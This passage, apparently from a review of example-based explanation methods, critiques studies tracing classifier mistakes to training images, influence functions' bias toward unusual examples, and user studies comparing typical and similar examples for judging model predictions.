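Random order is a weak comparison here too. Mislabelled pictures cause large updates because their loss is high, so sorting pictures by their loss during training might find as many mistakes without a record of weight changes, but Khadivpour and colleagues didn't try this.

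Khadivpour and colleagues also used their records to look for patterns in whole classes. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, they made a table with one row per digit and one column per output unit. Each cell held the sum of the changes that images of that digit had made to that unit. The largest values were on the diagonal, where the digit and the unit match. They present this as support for their method, but the update rule nearly guarantees this pattern. Images of a 3 push the unit for "3" up and all other images push it down, so the diagonal would stand out even in a network that had learned very little.

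The rest of the table is more specific to this network. The values were especially low for the pairs 3 and 5, 2 and 7, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9, which often compete because they look alike. Someone debugging the network could learn from this which digits it had trouble telling apart during training. They could get much of the same information by counting how often the network confused each pair, which takes far less storage.

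### How a few unusual examples come to dominate

In another experiment, Khadivpour and colleagues trained a network on all ten classes of clothes and tested it on 600 pictures, of which it misclassified 70. For four common kinds of mistake, they checked how many of the pictures led to the same training image:

| True class | Network's answer | Mistakes | Mistakes that share one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
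| Pullover | Coat | 7 | 6 |
| Shirt | T-shirt | 7 | 5 |
| Shirt | Pullover | 3 | 3 |
| T-shirt | Shirt | 7 | 5 |

The method traced 19 of these 24 mistakes to just four training images. Khadivpour and colleagues suggest that such images show where the model performs poorly, and that removing them from the training data might help. They didn't test this, and they don't report which training images the method finds for the network's correct answers. If it traces most correctly classified coats to the same image as the misclassified pullovers, we learn nothing about the mistake from that image, and removing it could do harm.

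Some repetition is inevitable because the lookup table is fixed. But the stored example is also likely to be unusual, because the network keeps making large errors on unusual examples. Suppose the error on an ordinary coat is 0.5 in the first pass through the data and halves with every pass, because training on the other coats also reduces it. Training on the other coats doesn't reduce the error on an oddly shaped coat, which stays at 0.5. Over ten passes, the errors add up to about 1 for the ordinary coat and 5 for the odd one. If the size of each update is proportional to the error, the odd coat's updates also total about five times as much, so it will be the explanation for every input that activates this unit, including ordinary coats.

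Barshan and colleagues describe the same problem for influence functions. In their illustration, a straight line separates two groups of points, and the most influential training example for any input is always one of the same six. The model has a high loss on all six. When they corrected for each example's overall effect on the model, the most influential example was one of 66.

They also checked by retraining that the unusual examples matter. For each of 100 handwritten digits, and separately for each measure, they removed the training image ranked most influential and retrained a simple classifier. Removing the images picked by influence functions changed the model about ten times as much as removing those picked by the corrected measure. An unusual example can therefore have a large effect on a model and still explain a particular answer poorly, because its effect isn't specific to that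 answer.

Barshan and colleagues conclude that the best kind of example depends on who will use it. Unusual examples suit a developer debugging the model but are unsatisfying for an ordinary user, who may lose confidence in the model after seeing the same strange picture given as the reason for several different answers. This fits the results for the lookup method, which worked best for finding mistakes in the training data.

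### Typical examples and wrong answers

Recent user studies suggest that ordinary users need typical examples. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they didn't know. For each digit, participants saw three training images from the class the network had predicted and rated how correct the prediction was. The network was wrong on half of the 36 digits.

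One group saw the training images that the network treated as most similar to the new one. The other group saw images chosen to be typical of the predicted class. To find these, Ford and Keane took the pixel-by-pixel median of all training images in the class and looked for images that matched it in the regions that matter for recognising the class.

| | Similar images | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
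| Correct judgements of the network's answers | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Average rating of correct answers (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Average rating of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Typical images made people more critical of wrong answers without making them more critical of correct ones. This is probably because a similar image can hide a mistake. If the network misreads an unusual 4 as a 7, the most similar 7s will be unusual too, so the answer will look plausible, whereas the 4 would look out of place next to typical 7s.

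Both groups saw images of the predicted class, so knowing the class can't explain the difference. This makes the study a better test of how to choose examples than the 300-person study. But this study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either kind of image was better than none. The two groups found the explanations about equally helpful and trusted the system about equally, so asking for their opinions wouldn't have revealed the improvement.

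Ford and Keane didn't test the lookup method. Its images are often unusual and don't have to resemble the new image, so they may have the advantages of neither kind. Adding most responsible images as a third group in the same experiment would test this fairly.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested examples with an agent, which makes the study closer to the Mario editor. The agent drives a car in a simple racing game. The method picks one typical situation for each action, such as braking or turning left, and a modified version of the agent chooses an action by comparing the current situation with these examples. One group of 25 people saw the examples, and another 25 were told that no explanation was available. Everyone then rated whether the car would drive safely in 20 situations.

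In the ten situations from the normal game, where the car drove safely, the groups gave similar ratings. The other ten had unfamiliar roads and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them. In those, the people who had seen the examples gave lower, more accurate ratings. But because the car failed only in the unfamiliar situations, a person could do well by distrusting anything that looked different from the examples, without knowing how the agent makes decisions. Random pictures from the normal game might have worked just as well.

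Other studies have found that people struggle to catch a model's mistakes even when they are shown examples. In *EPIC* (2025), which explains image classifiers with typical parts of training images, participants could confirm correct predictions but had difficulty recognising wrong ones. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that example-based explanations often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, including incorrect ones. A Mario designer who is shown a finished level as an example, for instance, could keep a misplaced Goomba because the example makes it look intentional.

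The medical evidence is more encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and found that explanations based on examples gave the most consistently positive results of any type, although only 11 of the studies included them. In one study with 16 clinicians, seeing similar cases raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The reviewers think examples help because doctors have to compare cases actively, whereas they can look at a highlighted region passively.

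Little of this evidence concerns training examples that shaped a model. The most common method in the group was the counterfactual, an artificially altered version of the patient's image that would change the AI's answer. The strongest study also used counterfactuals, and its 118 participants weren't medical experts. Only two of the 51 studies used influence functions. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, mostly because so few clinicians took part.

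For language models, even less is known. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people may not be able to interpret the results of methods that trace outputs to training data in a way that reflects how the model works. It says that whether non-experts could use such methods effectively "remains to be seen".
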